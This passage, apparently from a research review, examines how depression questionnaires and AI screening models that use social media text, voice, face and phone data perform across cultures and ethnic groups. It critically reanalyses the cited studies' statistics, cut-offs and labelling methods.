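Still, a small average effect can matter close to the cut-off. In the earlier example, the biased fatigue item raised the average total from 9.6 in A to 10.1 in B. If totals vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2, about 52% of people in A and 62% in B would score 10 or more, though they are equally depressed. For someone who would typically score 3 or 4, the same bias would make no practical difference. Most people in a general survey have low scores, so a study that reports only the effect on group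 averages can understate how much a biased item affects people near the cut-off.

DIF also matters more for systems that score each item separately, such as HiMA-MDD, because errors that cancel out in the total score remain in the item scores.

### Single symptoms in China and Canada

Dere and colleagues say that researchers testing whether a total score is fair should worry only about large differential item functioning (DIF), while those studying how depression differs between cultures should also look at small DIF, because each symptom matters in its own right. Their own study had the second aim and used symptom ratings from the structured interviews with Ryder's Chinese and Canadian outpatients.

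The Chinese patients reported fewer psychological symptoms overall than the Canadians, so Dere and colleagues looked for symptoms that departed from that pattern. Relative to their other psychological symptoms, the Chinese patients reported more depressed mood (by 0.42 standard deviations) and more "suppressed emotions" (by 0.55), while the Canadians reported more hopelessness (by 0.38). The label "suppressed emotions" is misleading, because patients were asked whether they had stopped reacting emotionally to events that would normally affect them. Even without adjusting for other psychological symptoms, the Chinese patients' ratings for depressed mood and suppressed emotions were slightly higher than the Canadians'.

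The Canadians' emphasis on psychological symptoms was mainly about thoughts, such as the belief that things will not improve, and not about sadness. A model or prompt that treats all psychological symptoms as "Western" might therefore give low mood too little weight when screening people in China, even though it was one of the psychological symptoms that the Chinese patients reported most readily.

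In Ryder's sample, 56% of the Chinese patients volunteered depressed mood, compared with 9% in Kleinman's study at the same institution about 25 years earlier. The two groups of patients were chosen differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Dere and colleagues think the accepted way of presenting distress had changed within a generation. By the time of Ryder's study, clinicians there rarely diagnosed neurasthenia. Training data from the older period may therefore not reflect how later patients present distress.

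The bodily symptoms held a surprise too. The Chinese patients reported more of the typical ones, such as insomnia and loss of appetite, and none of these departed significantly from the general pattern. But the "atypical" ones, which mostly run in the opposite direction, were generally more common in Toronto:

| Symptom | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| Increased appetite | 1.1% | 11.2% |
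| Oversleeping | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| Agitation | 22.3% | 18.7% |

All the differences except the one in agitation were statistically significant. Among patients who met the criteria for a major depressive episode, 17.4% in Toronto and 4.6% in Changsha had atypical depression, although these were only 12 and 4 people. Other researchers had usually left these symptoms out of their comparisons, so the claim that Chinese patients have more somatic symptoms applied to only some of them.

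A patient in Changsha who can't sleep or eat and a patient in Toronto who oversleeps and overeats can give identical answers on the PHQ-9. A model that receives sleep data from a phone could produce very different results for them, even though their labels are the same.

In *Factor analysis of depression symptoms across five broad cultural groups*, Goodmann, Daouk and colleagues analysed responses from 6,982 people who had completed a longer, 18-item form in an online screening study. They grouped people by language and country: Spanish speakers in Latin America, English speakers in Southeast Asia, English speakers in Western countries, Russian speakers in the former Soviet bloc and Chinese speakers in China. They looked at which symptoms tended to occur together in each group.

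In most groups, the items about suicide formed their own cluster, but among the Latin Americans they clustered with worthlessness. The core symptoms of depression tended to cluster with physical symptoms in every group except the Russian speakers. These differences bear on configural invariance, the lowest level of invariance. But the method doesn't test whether the clusters differ by more than chance, and the groups ranged from 642 to 3,411 people, so some clusters are less certain than others. The participants were also a select group, since they had sought out a depression test online and those in Southeast Asia had taken it in English.

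### Biases that invariance tests cannot detect

All these tests take the list of items as given, so passing them shows that the items work alike in both groups, but not that they are the right items for either. If headaches or "thinking too much" are among the main signs of depression in a community, a form that leaves them out can still pass every test, as long as the nine symptoms it does include are related to each other in the usual way.

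The tests also cannot detect a bias that affects every item in proportion to its loading. Suppose people in group B answer as if they were less depressed than they are, by an amount c. Then:

item score = intercept + loading × (underlying depression − c) + error

People with less depression would give these same answers. The intercepts and loadings match those in group A, so the form passes every level of measurement invariance testing, and the software gives group B a lower depression estimate. Data from the form alone cannot show whether group B is healthier or only more reticent about symptoms.

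If a group understates only some symptoms, the tests can detect that its answers to those items are inconsistent with its answers to the rest, but not which answers are biased. A group that understates low mood and guilt looks the same as a group that overstates fatigue and poor sleep. Researchers have to assume that certain items are unbiased and judge the others against them. That choice can affect whether they find that Chinese patients "somatize" or that Canadians "psychologize".

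Galenkamp and colleagues conclude from their tests that the ethnic differences in Amsterdam reflect real differences in symptoms. On the PHQ-9, 26.4% of Turkish women and 8.5% of Dutch women scored 10 or more. An earlier Amsterdam study that used a diagnostic interview partly supports this conclusion. It found depressive disorders in 15% of Turkish people and 4% of Dutch people, but in only 1% of Surinamese people, whereas both Surinamese groups were above the Dutch on the PHQ-9. The samples may have differed, or one of the two methods may work differently for Surinamese people in a way that invariance tests on the questionnaire did not detect. The interview is also an imperfect standard, since other researchers found that five of its items worked differently for Turkish and Dutch people.

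### Cut-offs checked against diagnostic interviews

The invariance studies do not show whether 10 is the right cut-off everywhere. *International comparability of depression scores from self-report scales* (Löwe and Kohlmann, 2023), a commentary on the 27-country study, points out that the study did not compare cut-offs, so it cannot show whether the same one is valid in different countries. To test a cut-off, researchers have to interview people and compare the resulting diagnoses with their questionnaire scores. Such work often comes later, if at all. *Psychometric Validation of the Kazakh Version of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (2026) supports the structure of the new Kazakh form but cautions that nobody has yet established its accuracy as a screening tool.

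Where researchers have done the interviews, the results vary widely. *People with diabetes need a lower cut-off than others for depression screening* cites an analysis of 36 studies in which the best cut-off ranged from 4 to 16. The table below gives examples from five countries. The Chinese figure comes from *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*, the Spanish one from *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients*, and both Japanese ones from *Screening for Major Depressive Disorder with the Patient Health Questionnaire*. The other two are cited in *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* and *Low levels of serum urate*, a study of older Koreans.

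| People tested | Best cut-off |
|---|---|
| Older people in rural China | 8 |
| Primary-care patients in Spain | 14 |
| Patients at a university hospital clinic in Japan | 11 |
| Patients at a rural hospital in Japan | 5 |
| Icelanders | 11 or 12 |
| Koreans over 60 | 5 |

Age may explain as much of the variation in these cut-offs as country does. The two Japanese cut-offs are further apart than the Chinese and Icelandic ones, and the patients' average age was 73.5 at the rural hospital and 51.7 at the university clinic. All three of the lowest cut-offs in the table come from older people.

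The choice of patients also affects which cut-off works best. In the Spanish study, 88% of the people who scored 10 or more had depression. Given the form's sensitivity and specificity there, this implies that about 72% of everyone in the study was depressed, a far higher share than in an ordinary waiting room. The patients without depression may well have had other emotional problems that raised their scores, and a higher cut-off would then be needed to distinguish them from the patients with depression.

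The best cut-off in a study can also be only slightly better than the alternatives. The Spanish researchers chose the score with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index was 0.66 at a cut-off of 14 and 0.62 at 10, a difference that another sample could easily reverse.

When these scores are used as labels, the errors at the usual cut-off matter more than which cut-off is best. The Chinese and Spanish studies both checked the form against the same type of clinical interview. In rural China, a cut-off of 10 missed 17% of the people with depression and wrongly included 5% of those without it. In Spain, it missed 5% and wrongly included 33%. If a developer pooled the two datasets and labelled everyone with a score of 10 or more as depressed, the model would learn from Chinese data that labelled some depressed people as healthy and Spanish data that labelled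 many people without depression as depressed.

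## Tests of models that read social media posts

Few people who post on social media have filled in a PHQ-9 for researchers, so most models that screen posts for depression learn from what users say publicly about themselves. Researchers have tested some of these models on people from other countries and ethnic groups. The models usually do worse, but it is often hard to tell how much of the drop is due to culture.

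### How a model finds depression in posts

The simplest models count words in categories, like the LIWC program described earlier. *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* (Loveys, Torrez and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier findings that people with depression wrote more about themselves, sleep and health, wrote less about leisure, and used more words for sadness, anxiety and anger. Researchers usually interpret frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" as a sign that someone's attention has turned inward. Most of these studies used data from white Western users, or did not report who the users were.

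Each word category is only weakly correlated with depression, so a model has to combine many of them to be useful. In *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, the categories linked to both loneliness and depression had correlations with depression of at most 0.16. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a study of 1,000 Facebook users in which the combined prediction correlated at 0.39 with people's level of depression.

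Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "worthless", "crap" and "absolute", instead of relying on a ready-made dictionary. They then measure how much each person uses each group. Language models turn a whole passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects the words in context. A developer can train a simple regression on those numbers or "fine-tune" the language model by adjusting its weights for the task.

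### Self-disclosure as a label

To train a model, researchers often search posts for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression". They label the people who wrote them as depressed and use other people as controls. They usually delete the disclosures so that the model can't simply detect them.

Searching posts for phrases that suggest depression also finds many people who are not depressed. Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, found 16,112 Twitter users who had written something like "I am depressed" or "I want to die". They read the posts of 1,556 of these users and judged 267 disclosures (17%) to be genuine. Their examples of false matches include a football fan who was depressed because Manchester United had lost.

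Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, used a language model to find posts on the Chinese site Weibo that mention a diagnosis, medication, treatment or the writer's own disorder. They checked 100 posts that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. Three researchers judged, by majority, that 88 of the accepted posts and 18 of the rejected ones were relevant. The reported figure is therefore that the model found 83% of the relevant posts (88 of 106), but this depends on having checked equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. If the model rejected nine posts for each one it accepted, and these samples were typical, it would have found only 35% of the relevant posts.

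Even a model that made no errors would only identify people who had claimed to be depressed. To make that claim, a person has to know the word, think it applies to them and be willing to say so publicly. If the search phrase includes "diagnosed", they also need to have seen a doctor. The men in Dhaka who called their condition "tension" would not turn up in such a search, and some of them could end up among the controls. The test would then have the same fault as the incomplete clinic records described earlier.

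### Early comparisons between cultures

In 2017, De Choudhury and colleagues compared tweets from the United States and Britain with tweets from India and South Africa, all by people who had disclosed depression, another mental illness or suicidal thoughts. According to Loveys and colleagues, the Indian and South African users expressed less sadness, anger and anxiety, and wrote less about health and the body but more about the shame of having a mental illness.

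Loveys and colleagues looked for differences between ethnic groups within the United States by analysing messages from 1,593 users of 7 Cups of Tea, an anonymous service where people chat with trained volunteers. All of these users had given depression as their main reason for joining. Asian and Pacific Islander users expressed less negative emotion than the other groups and were less open about health and death. The study was exploratory and reported no significance tests, and only 92 of the users were Black.

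Both studies found fewer words about health where research on somatization might suggest more. The setting may explain this, because someone who joins a chat service for depression has already decided what the problem is and does not need to offer a physical complaint to get a doctor's attention.

Neither result shows that a screening model would fail. Loveys and colleagues studied only people who said they were depressed. If Asian Americans who are not depressed also express less negative emotion, words for negative emotion might distinguish depressed from non-depressed Asian Americans as well as they do among White users, although the model would need a lower threshold.

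Rai, Shelat and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media*, studied 1,200 Reddit users in India and 1,200 of similar age and gender elsewhere, about 95% of them in Western countries. All had posted in forums about mental health, and the controls were people from the same places who hadn't. Use of "I" correlated three times as strongly with being in the Western mental-health group as with being in the Indian one. The Indian users more often asked for advice and wrote about exams, college and family, while the Western users wrote more about symptoms, diagnoses and drugs or alcohol.

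Some of these findings conflict with earlier ones. Sadness was more strongly associated with the Indian group than with the Western one, whereas De Choudhury and colleagues had found less of it in India and South Africa. This might be because Reddit is more anonymous than Twitter. The results on bodily symptoms also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract of an earlier version, *Studying Differential Mental Health Expressions in India* (2024), describes illness words as exclusive to the Indian group and links this to bodily symptoms. In the later version, illness words were about equally associated with both groups, and health-related words in general were more weakly associated with the Indian group.

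Rai and colleagues also asked two clinical psychologists in India whether the topics were common among their patients. Both psychologists rated 80% of the 20 most typical topics as common, but only 56% of all 109 topics linked to the Indian group were rated common by at least one of them. Video games and programming were among the topics they did not recognise. The researchers suggest that these topics could point to isolation among undiagnosed young people, but they could also reflect who uses Reddit.

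A model distinguished the Indian mental-health group from the other three groups with an AUC of 0.85. This is weaker evidence of a cultural difference in depression than it sounds, because the model relied partly on phrases such as "from india". The label also showed only that a person belonged to a forum, and the forums covered addiction and schizophrenia as well as depression.

### A test in seven countries

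Ali and colleagues tested how well depression models work on users from other countries. They trained the models on two existing Twitter datasets that identify depressed users by self-disclosure. For training, CLPsych supplied 327 depressed users and 570 controls, with up to 3,000 posts per user. The other dataset, usually called MTL, supplied 1,520 depressed users and 1,520 controls, with posts from a single month.

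For the new test, the team searched geotagged tweets from 2015 to 2022 and assigned each user to the country where most of their earlier geotagged tweets came from. Two researchers then checked the disclosures by hand, reading earlier tweets when a post was unclear. The final sample had 267 depressed users who wrote mainly in English and 264 controls from the same countries.

On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression using 7,000 word features and fine-tuned MentalLongformer, a language model already trained on text about mental health. The table shows the share of depressed users that each model identified.

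| Test users | Depressed users | Word model, CLPsych | Word model, MTL | MentalLongformer, CLPsych | MentalLongformer, MTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | – | 83% | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Australia | 31 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 53% | 84% | 37% | 95% |
| United States | 64 | 53% | 75% | 42% | 84% |
| South Africa | 35 | 45% | 28% | 20% | 71% |
| Philippines | 58 | 39% | 8% | 18% | 31% |
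| India | 19 | 10% | 26% | 15% | 68% |
| Nigeria | 15 | 13% | 13% | 6% | 33% |

Every model found a smaller share of depressed users in the Global South (the last four countries) than in the Global North. MentalLongformer found 90% in the North and 48% in the South when trained on MTL, and 45% and 17% when trained on CLPsych. The word model found 76% and 17% when trained on MTL. For the word model trained on CLPsych, the paper reports 47% and 17%, but its country figures work out to about 55% and 33%.

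The differences between the seven countries were statistically significant, but the differences within the North and within the South were not, so the ranking of individual countries means little. If a model finds 2 of 15 depressed Nigerian users, its true detection rate could be from about 2% to 40%. Ali and colleagues write that all the models struggled with users from Nigeria and India, but MentalLongformer trained on MTL found 68% of the depressed Indian users, and its F1 was higher for India (0.70) than for the United States (0.64).

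The model also raised many false alarms in the North, where its F1 was 0.68. A model that flagged everyone would score 0.67 in a test where half the users are depressed. If each region had equal numbers of depressed users and controls, the published figures imply that the model flagged about 75% of controls in the North and 24% in the South. It flagged users in the North much more often whether or not they were depressed, which accounts for much of its apparent advantage there. The sum of its sensitivity and specificity was no higher in the North than in the South.

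MentalLongformer trained on CLPsych gives better evidence of a real gap. It detected 45% of the depressed users in the North but only 17% in the South. It raised few false alarms in either region, and roughly four in five of the people it flagged in each region were depressed. The hypothetical populations A and B described earlier show the same pattern.

### What a test in English controls for

Everyone in the test wrote mainly in English on the same website, so translation errors and differences between websites can't explain the gap between North and South. Ali and colleagues also used the same search phrases and rules for judging disclosures in every country.

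People use English differently in different countries. "God" was among the most common words for Nigerian and Indian users, while "work", "day" and "time" ranked high in the Global North. These differences in everyday conversation may have nothing to do with depression. Some users also mixed languages within a post, and Twitter's language filter didn't catch it. The models misclassified one person who wrote in English about feeling worthless and dead inside, then switched to Tagalog to wish for a very long holiday. Ali and colleagues found no such mixing among users in the Global North.

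The test also leaves out most people in the Global South. Only about 1% of tweets carry a location, and people who tweet mainly in English in India or the Philippines are probably better educated than average. The test also identifies depressed users by phrases such as "I am depressed", so it excludes depressed people who write in Hindi or who write in English about a sinking heart. The model misses half or more of the depressed people who use the expected phrases, and it is unlikely to do better with people who describe depression differently.

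The study may overstate the role of symptoms, because ordinary differences in English also cause the models to make errors. It may still understate how poorly such models would perform among the general population of these countries.

### A change of website without a change of culture

A model can also lose much of its accuracy when tested on other data from the Global North. The F1 of MentalLongformer trained on MTL fell from 0.92 on its original dataset to 0.68 on data from the North and 0.56 on data from the South. The first drop was twice as large as the second, but for the other models with consistent figures, the second drop was larger.

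In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained language models on English-language posts labelled as showing depression, anxiety, stress or none of these, then tested them on other English-language datasets. AUC was above 0.98 on held-out posts from the training collection. For the three models that had not already seen the Reddit test data, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets. The ten words that most influenced predictions in the training data usually had no overlap with the ten most influential words in the new data.

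Some of that loss has causes other than the change of website. The Reddit and Twitter posts had emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted by counting sad comments as depression and angry ones as stress, so the models were tested on a different kind of label from the one they had learned to predict. The new posts were also much shorter, averaging 14 to 19 words instead of 118. Still, a drop of more than 30% with no deliberate change of culture is a reason for caution about studies that compare, for example, American tweets with Chinese posts. When Jin and colleagues compared Weibo with Twitter, they often found larger differences between the two sites than between people with different disorders.

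### Black and White Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, avoided most of these complications. Their 868 participants, half Black and half White, all lived in the United States, spoke English and used Facebook. The two groups had similar ages and proportions of women. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, so nobody had to disclose depression in public to be counted as depressed.

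To see whether a marker works differently by race, a researcher can fit an equation of this kind:

use of "I" = a + b × PHQ-9 + c × Black + d × (PHQ-9 × Black)

The variable "Black" is 1 for Black participants and 0 for White participants. Each extra point on the PHQ-9 therefore goes with a change of b in the use of "I" among White participants and b + d among Black participants. If d is zero, the marker works equally well for both groups. Rai and colleagues found that White participants used "I" more the more depressed they were, but that Black participants' use of "I" had no relation to depression. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person as White participants' did, so a lack of variation can't explain the result.

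In the whole sample, 23 negative-emotion topics were associated with higher PHQ-9 scores. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, were related to depression only among White participants. The researchers found no significant racial difference for the other 18.

They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from one group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

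| Training data and method | White users | Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts, words and topics | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts, words and topics | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White users' posts, BERT embeddings | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black users' posts, BERT embeddings | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The best correlation for White users, 0.39, matches the earlier Facebook study. Squaring the correlations shows that the same model accounted for 15% of the variation in White users' scores but under 2% in Black users'. Training on Black users' own posts did not improve predictions for them. This is the study's most worrying result, because the usual advice for a model that fails a group is to collect data from that group.

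Errors like these could also distort public-health statistics. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* describes programs meant to scan posts for rises in depression across a population. Mayor and Bietti (2023), in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, found that words typical of depression, including "I", were more common in American counties with larger ethnic minority populations. If Black Twitter users, like those on Facebook, write "I" more often whether or not they are depressed, a model that relies on such words could show high rates of depression in Black communities while failing to identify the individuals who have it.

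### Why the models did worse for Black users

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. The first suggestion goes further than their results, because the correlation of 0.13, though weak, was significantly above zero, and most of the negative topics showed no significant difference by race. The second is more plausible. They also mention research suggesting that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans combine this with a more social view of the self, which could change what using the word "I" indicates.

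De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the problem may be Facebook, where posts are public and Black users who expect prejudice as well as stigma may discuss their distress only in private. Sunny Rai, the study's lead author, also mentioned stigma in an interview with Penn Medicine. The flat lines for self-criticism and worthlessness fit this explanation, but they would also appear if these feelings were a smaller part of depression for Black participants. Comparing the same people's public posts with their private messages would help to distinguish between these explanations.

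There is a little evidence that gaps between groups can also appear in settings more private than social media. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used transcripts of American clinical interviews, labelled with the PHQ-8. A fine-tuned language model's sensitivity was 25 percentage points lower for African American participants than for White participants, and 71 points lower for Hispanic participants than for White participants. But only nine of the depressed participants were African American and three were Hispanic, so a single person could change the sensitivity for Hispanic participants by 33 points.

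Rai also told Penn Medicine that models might need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts. The two groups supplied similar amounts, so a shortage alone doesn't explain why the White-trained model did so well with White users. A shortage could still matter if signs of depression vary more among Black users, because with around 430 people in each group, a model would have little chance to learn several different patterns. De Freitas points out that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and cultural identity.

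Errors in the PHQ-9 are a less likely cause, because the form mostly worked the same way for Black and White patients in the studies described earlier. Even if Black participants understated every symptom by a similar amount, their scores would still rise and fall with their depression, so the correlation would remain.

In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) notes that a model trained on Black users' posts should do best with Black users, but it did better with White users (a correlation of 0.20, against 0.13 for Black users). Wang thinks this casts doubt on the results. The difference may be due to chance, because with groups of this size each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so the two figures are not reliably different. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is too large to dismiss as chance.

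Wang also objects that Rai and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, without fine-tuning it, and De Freitas expects newer models to interpret Black users' writing better. They may be right, though BERT did worse than simple word counts for both groups in Rai and colleagues' study. Junias and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini did better than the fine-tuned model in the interview study, but that racial disparities remained and changing the instructions did not effectively reduce them. Newer models can also reproduce stereotypes. Törnberg (2026) found in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* that 18 of 19 language models rated texts as more aggressive when the texts contained names associated with Black people, although that study did not involve depression.

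The Facebook result still needs a direct replication with a larger group and a current model. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, published in August 2026, still cited it as "emerging evidence".

### Depression words in other languages

The American comparison involves only English, in which people normally have to say "I" to talk about themselves. In Turkish, the verb ending can show who is speaking, so speakers often omit the pronoun, and including it may add emphasis. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* found no relation between first-person words and depression among young Turkish patients. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no such relation among Korean patients with bipolar disorder, and notes that Korean speakers often omit pronouns.

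Grammar can't be the whole explanation. Chinese speakers often omit pronouns too, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, found that students with depressive symptoms used "I" more when recalling bad memories. These students also used more negative words when recalling both good and bad memories. The task may matter as much as the language, because a student describing a painful memory has more reason to say "I" than someone posting about the news.

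Jin and colleagues also found that people who disclosed depression on Weibo used "I" more. Its share of words was 7.5 percentage points higher in their posts to depression communities than in control posts, and 3.7 points higher on their own pages. But they measured this after a language model had translated the posts into English, and a translator has to supply many of the pronouns that Chinese leaves out. The controls were also people who had posted about everyday subjects such as breakfast and shopping, and almost anyone else would seem self-focused by comparison.

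The original Chinese text gives firmer evidence on emotion. Negative words were more common among people who disclosed depression, by 2.5 points in the communities and 1.1 points on their own pages. Positive words were also slightly more common, whereas English-language studies have generally found fewer of them among people with depression. A model that treats positive words as a sign of health could therefore misclassify Weibo users even if their posts were translated perfectly.

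Models built for other languages don't necessarily do worse than English ones. In the meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, studies in English had a lower pooled accuracy (77%) than those in Chinese or other languages. The studies used different datasets, and accuracy depends on how many people in each are depressed, so this doesn't show that depression is easier to detect in Chinese. It does suggest that the difficulty comes more from applying a model to a new population than from a lack of detectable signs of depression.

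## Tests of models that use voice, face and phone data

A model that analyses how people speak rather than what they say might avoid some of the problems of models that read text. The woman with headaches and poor sleep never mentions low mood, but she may speak slowly, smile little and leave the house less than usual. If depression affected voice, face and movement in the same way everywhere, a model could detect it in someone who describes it in unfamiliar words or doesn't describe it at all. In most tests so far, models have done badly on data from another country. But the data usually differed in several other ways, and some of the models did hardly better on data from the country where they were developed.

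### What the models measure and why it may vary

*Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features* describes typical depressed speech as low, slow, hesitant and monotonous, and cites studies from the 1970s and 1980s that found slower speech and longer pauses. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* also lists changes in loudness and voice quality. To measure these features, software usually cuts a recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, measures pitch and loudness in each slice, and summarises the values. A monotonous voice, for example, has a narrow range of pitch. Newer systems use a speech model trained on thousands of hours of recordings to turn each clip into an embedding, much as language models do with text.

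Face-analysis software estimates the strength of "action units", which are numbered muscle movements. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, list the usual findings in depression: less of unit 12, which pulls the corners of the lips up, as in a smile; more of units 15, which pulls them down, and 17, which raises the chin; and less movement of the eyes and head. Phones supply step counts, location, nearby Wi-Fi signals, app use and how often the screen is on.

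Slow speech and a still head are probably signs of slowed movement, only one of the nine *DSM* symptoms. A depressed person without it may look and sound much as usual, so a model that relies on slowing would miss more people in a population where fewer depressed people have this symptom.

Language affects pitch in particular. In Mandarin, the syllable *ma* means "mother" when the pitch is high and level and "horse" when it dips and rises, so speakers have to vary their pitch to be understood, however they feel. Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, warn that these changes can mask the flat intonation that English-trained models treat as a sign of depression.

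Norms about showing emotion could change what a face reveals, as in the experiment described earlier in which depressed East Asians cried more at a sad film than other East Asians did. Daily habits could change what phone data reveal. Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, compared students in eight countries and found that cycling was associated with good moods in Denmark. In Britain, students were alone in 87% of their reports of bad mood and 68% of those of good mood. In China and Denmark, students were alone more often when they reported good moods than bad ones, so a model that had learned from British students to treat time alone as a sign of bad mood would be wrong there.

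### Early tests in Australia, the United States and Germany

In *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues tested voice models on recordings from three countries. The recordings had little in common:

| | Australia | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 severely depressed, 30 healthy | 19 severely depressed, 19 with low scores | 16 severely depressed, 16 with low scores |
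| Task | open-ended interview questions | clinical interview to rate severity | telling a story to a computer |
| Severity scale | QIDS-SR | HRSD | BDI |
| Equipment | one camera, one microphone | four cameras, two microphones | webcam and microphone |
| Speech in total | 119 minutes | 92 minutes | 24 minutes |

The researchers converted the severity scores to a single scale and adjusted the voice measurements for differences between speakers and between datasets. They measured accuracy as the mean of sensitivity and specificity (average recall), where chance is 50%. Models trained and tested within one dataset, with one person held out at a time, scored 83% in Australia, 82% in the United States and 97% in Germany. Pooling two or three datasets gave scores of 75% to 85%. Scores fell to between 40% and 58% when models were tested on a dataset that was not in their training data.

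Language doesn't explain this drop well, because models trained partly on English speakers scored low on other English speakers. A model trained on the American and German recordings scored 58% on the Australians, and one trained on the Australian and German recordings scored 55% on the Americans. A model trained only on English speakers scored 50% on the Germans, but each test included so few people that none of the three scores is clearly different from chance or from the others. Australians and Americans also differ less in culture than most pairs of populations in this field. The differences in task and equipment are therefore at least as likely to explain the drop.

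Alghowinem and colleagues took the good results from pooled training as evidence that language, culture and recording conditions did not affect their method. But the training data always included other people from the test speaker's own dataset, so the model could learn the signs of depression that worked in that dataset. The results support collecting varied training data, but they don't show that the signs are the same in each country. The groups were also unusually easy to tell apart because the datasets excluded people with moderate depression, who would be routinely screened in practice.

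An earlier study, *Cross cultural detection of depression from nonverbal behaviour* by Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues (2015), used eye gaze and head position in interviews from the same three countries. It also found that pooled training worked best and that accuracy fell on datasets the model had not seen.

### English-trained models and Mandarin speakers

Pattanayak and colleagues trained models on English speech and tested them on Mandarin. The English recordings came from E-DAIC, a collection of American interviews led by an animated character on a screen, and the Mandarin recordings came from MODMA, a set of structured interviews with 52 people in China. They cut the recordings into three-second clips and turned each clip into an embedding with WavLM, a speech model trained on 94,000 hours of English. They then trained several classifiers on the embeddings and labelled a speaker as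 depressed if the classifier labelled at least half of that person's clips as depressed.

The study compared a smaller and a larger version of WavLM on ten held-out Mandarin speakers, five depressed and five healthy. The table shows how many depressed and how many healthy speakers each English-trained classifier classified correctly.

| Classifier | Smaller WavLM | Larger WavLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 of 5 found, 5 of 5 cleared | 0 found, 5 cleared |
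| Linear support vector machine | 0 found, 5 cleared | 0 found, 5 cleared |
| CLeaD, the team's own network | 1 found, 5 cleared | 0 found, 5 cleared |
| Recurrent network | 3 found, 2 cleared | 5 found, 1 cleared |

The two linear classifiers labeled everyone healthy. The recurrent network identified more of the depressed speakers only because it flagged most people as depressed. With the smaller WavLM, it classified five of the ten people correctly, the number expected by chance. CLeaD's training is meant to bring the representations of depressed speakers of both languages closer together, but it had no Mandarin data in this test.

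A result of 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true sensitivity as high as 52%. It also doesn't show whether the linear classifiers had learned nothing useful about Mandarin speakers or had ranked them sensibly but used the wrong threshold. For example, if Mandarin's constant pitch movement makes every speaker sound lively by English standards, the classifiers could label all ten as healthy. An AUC would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one for this test.

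The larger WavLM did better than the smaller one on English speakers but worse on Mandarin speakers. With CLeaD, the AUC for English speakers rose from 0.78 to 0.84. On Mandarin clips, the F1 of the English-trained logistic regression fell from 0.21 to 0.12, and that of the support vector machine fell from 0.24 to 0.06. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest that the larger model had become more specialised in the sounds of English. This may be right, but the problem doesn't seem to be transfer between languages in general. The larger model also did worse with most classifiers trained and tested on Mandarin speakers, and it did better than the smaller model when linear classifiers were trained on Mandarin speakers and tested on English speakers.

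The paper also overstates how certain the difference is. For networks trained on both languages, it gives 95% intervals for F1 of 0.46 to 0.51 with the smaller model and 0.18 to 0.24 with the larger one. Intervals this narrow would be justified only if the 2,394 Mandarin test clips were independent observations, but the clips came from ten people.

The English-trained models failed the test, but models trained on Mandarin speakers nearly failed it too. With the smaller WavLM, the Mandarin-trained classifiers had an F1 of 0.29 to 0.53 on the ten speakers and an AUC of 0.48 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This within-target baseline matters most for the question of culture, because without it we can't tell how much accuracy a model loses by being trained on speakers from elsewhere.

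A second evaluation used all 52 Mandarin speakers, testing on each in turn after training on the other 51. With the smaller WavLM, the F1 for speakers ranged from 0.62 to 0.76, depending on the classifier. Since 23 of the 52 were depressed, flagging everyone would score 0.61, so only the better classifiers improved much on that. Mandarin voices seem to contain some information about depression, but a test on ten people is too small to show how much of it an English-trained model misses.

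### The same speaker in training and test data

Pattanayak and colleagues also measured the effect of a common mistake, which is to put clips from the same people in both the training and test sets. This happens when researchers assign clips at random, because a dataset of 52 people can yield thousands of three-second clips. All the clips from one person carry the same label, so a model can learn to recognise a voice and repeat its label. A model that recognised every voice would score 100% without detecting any signs of depression.

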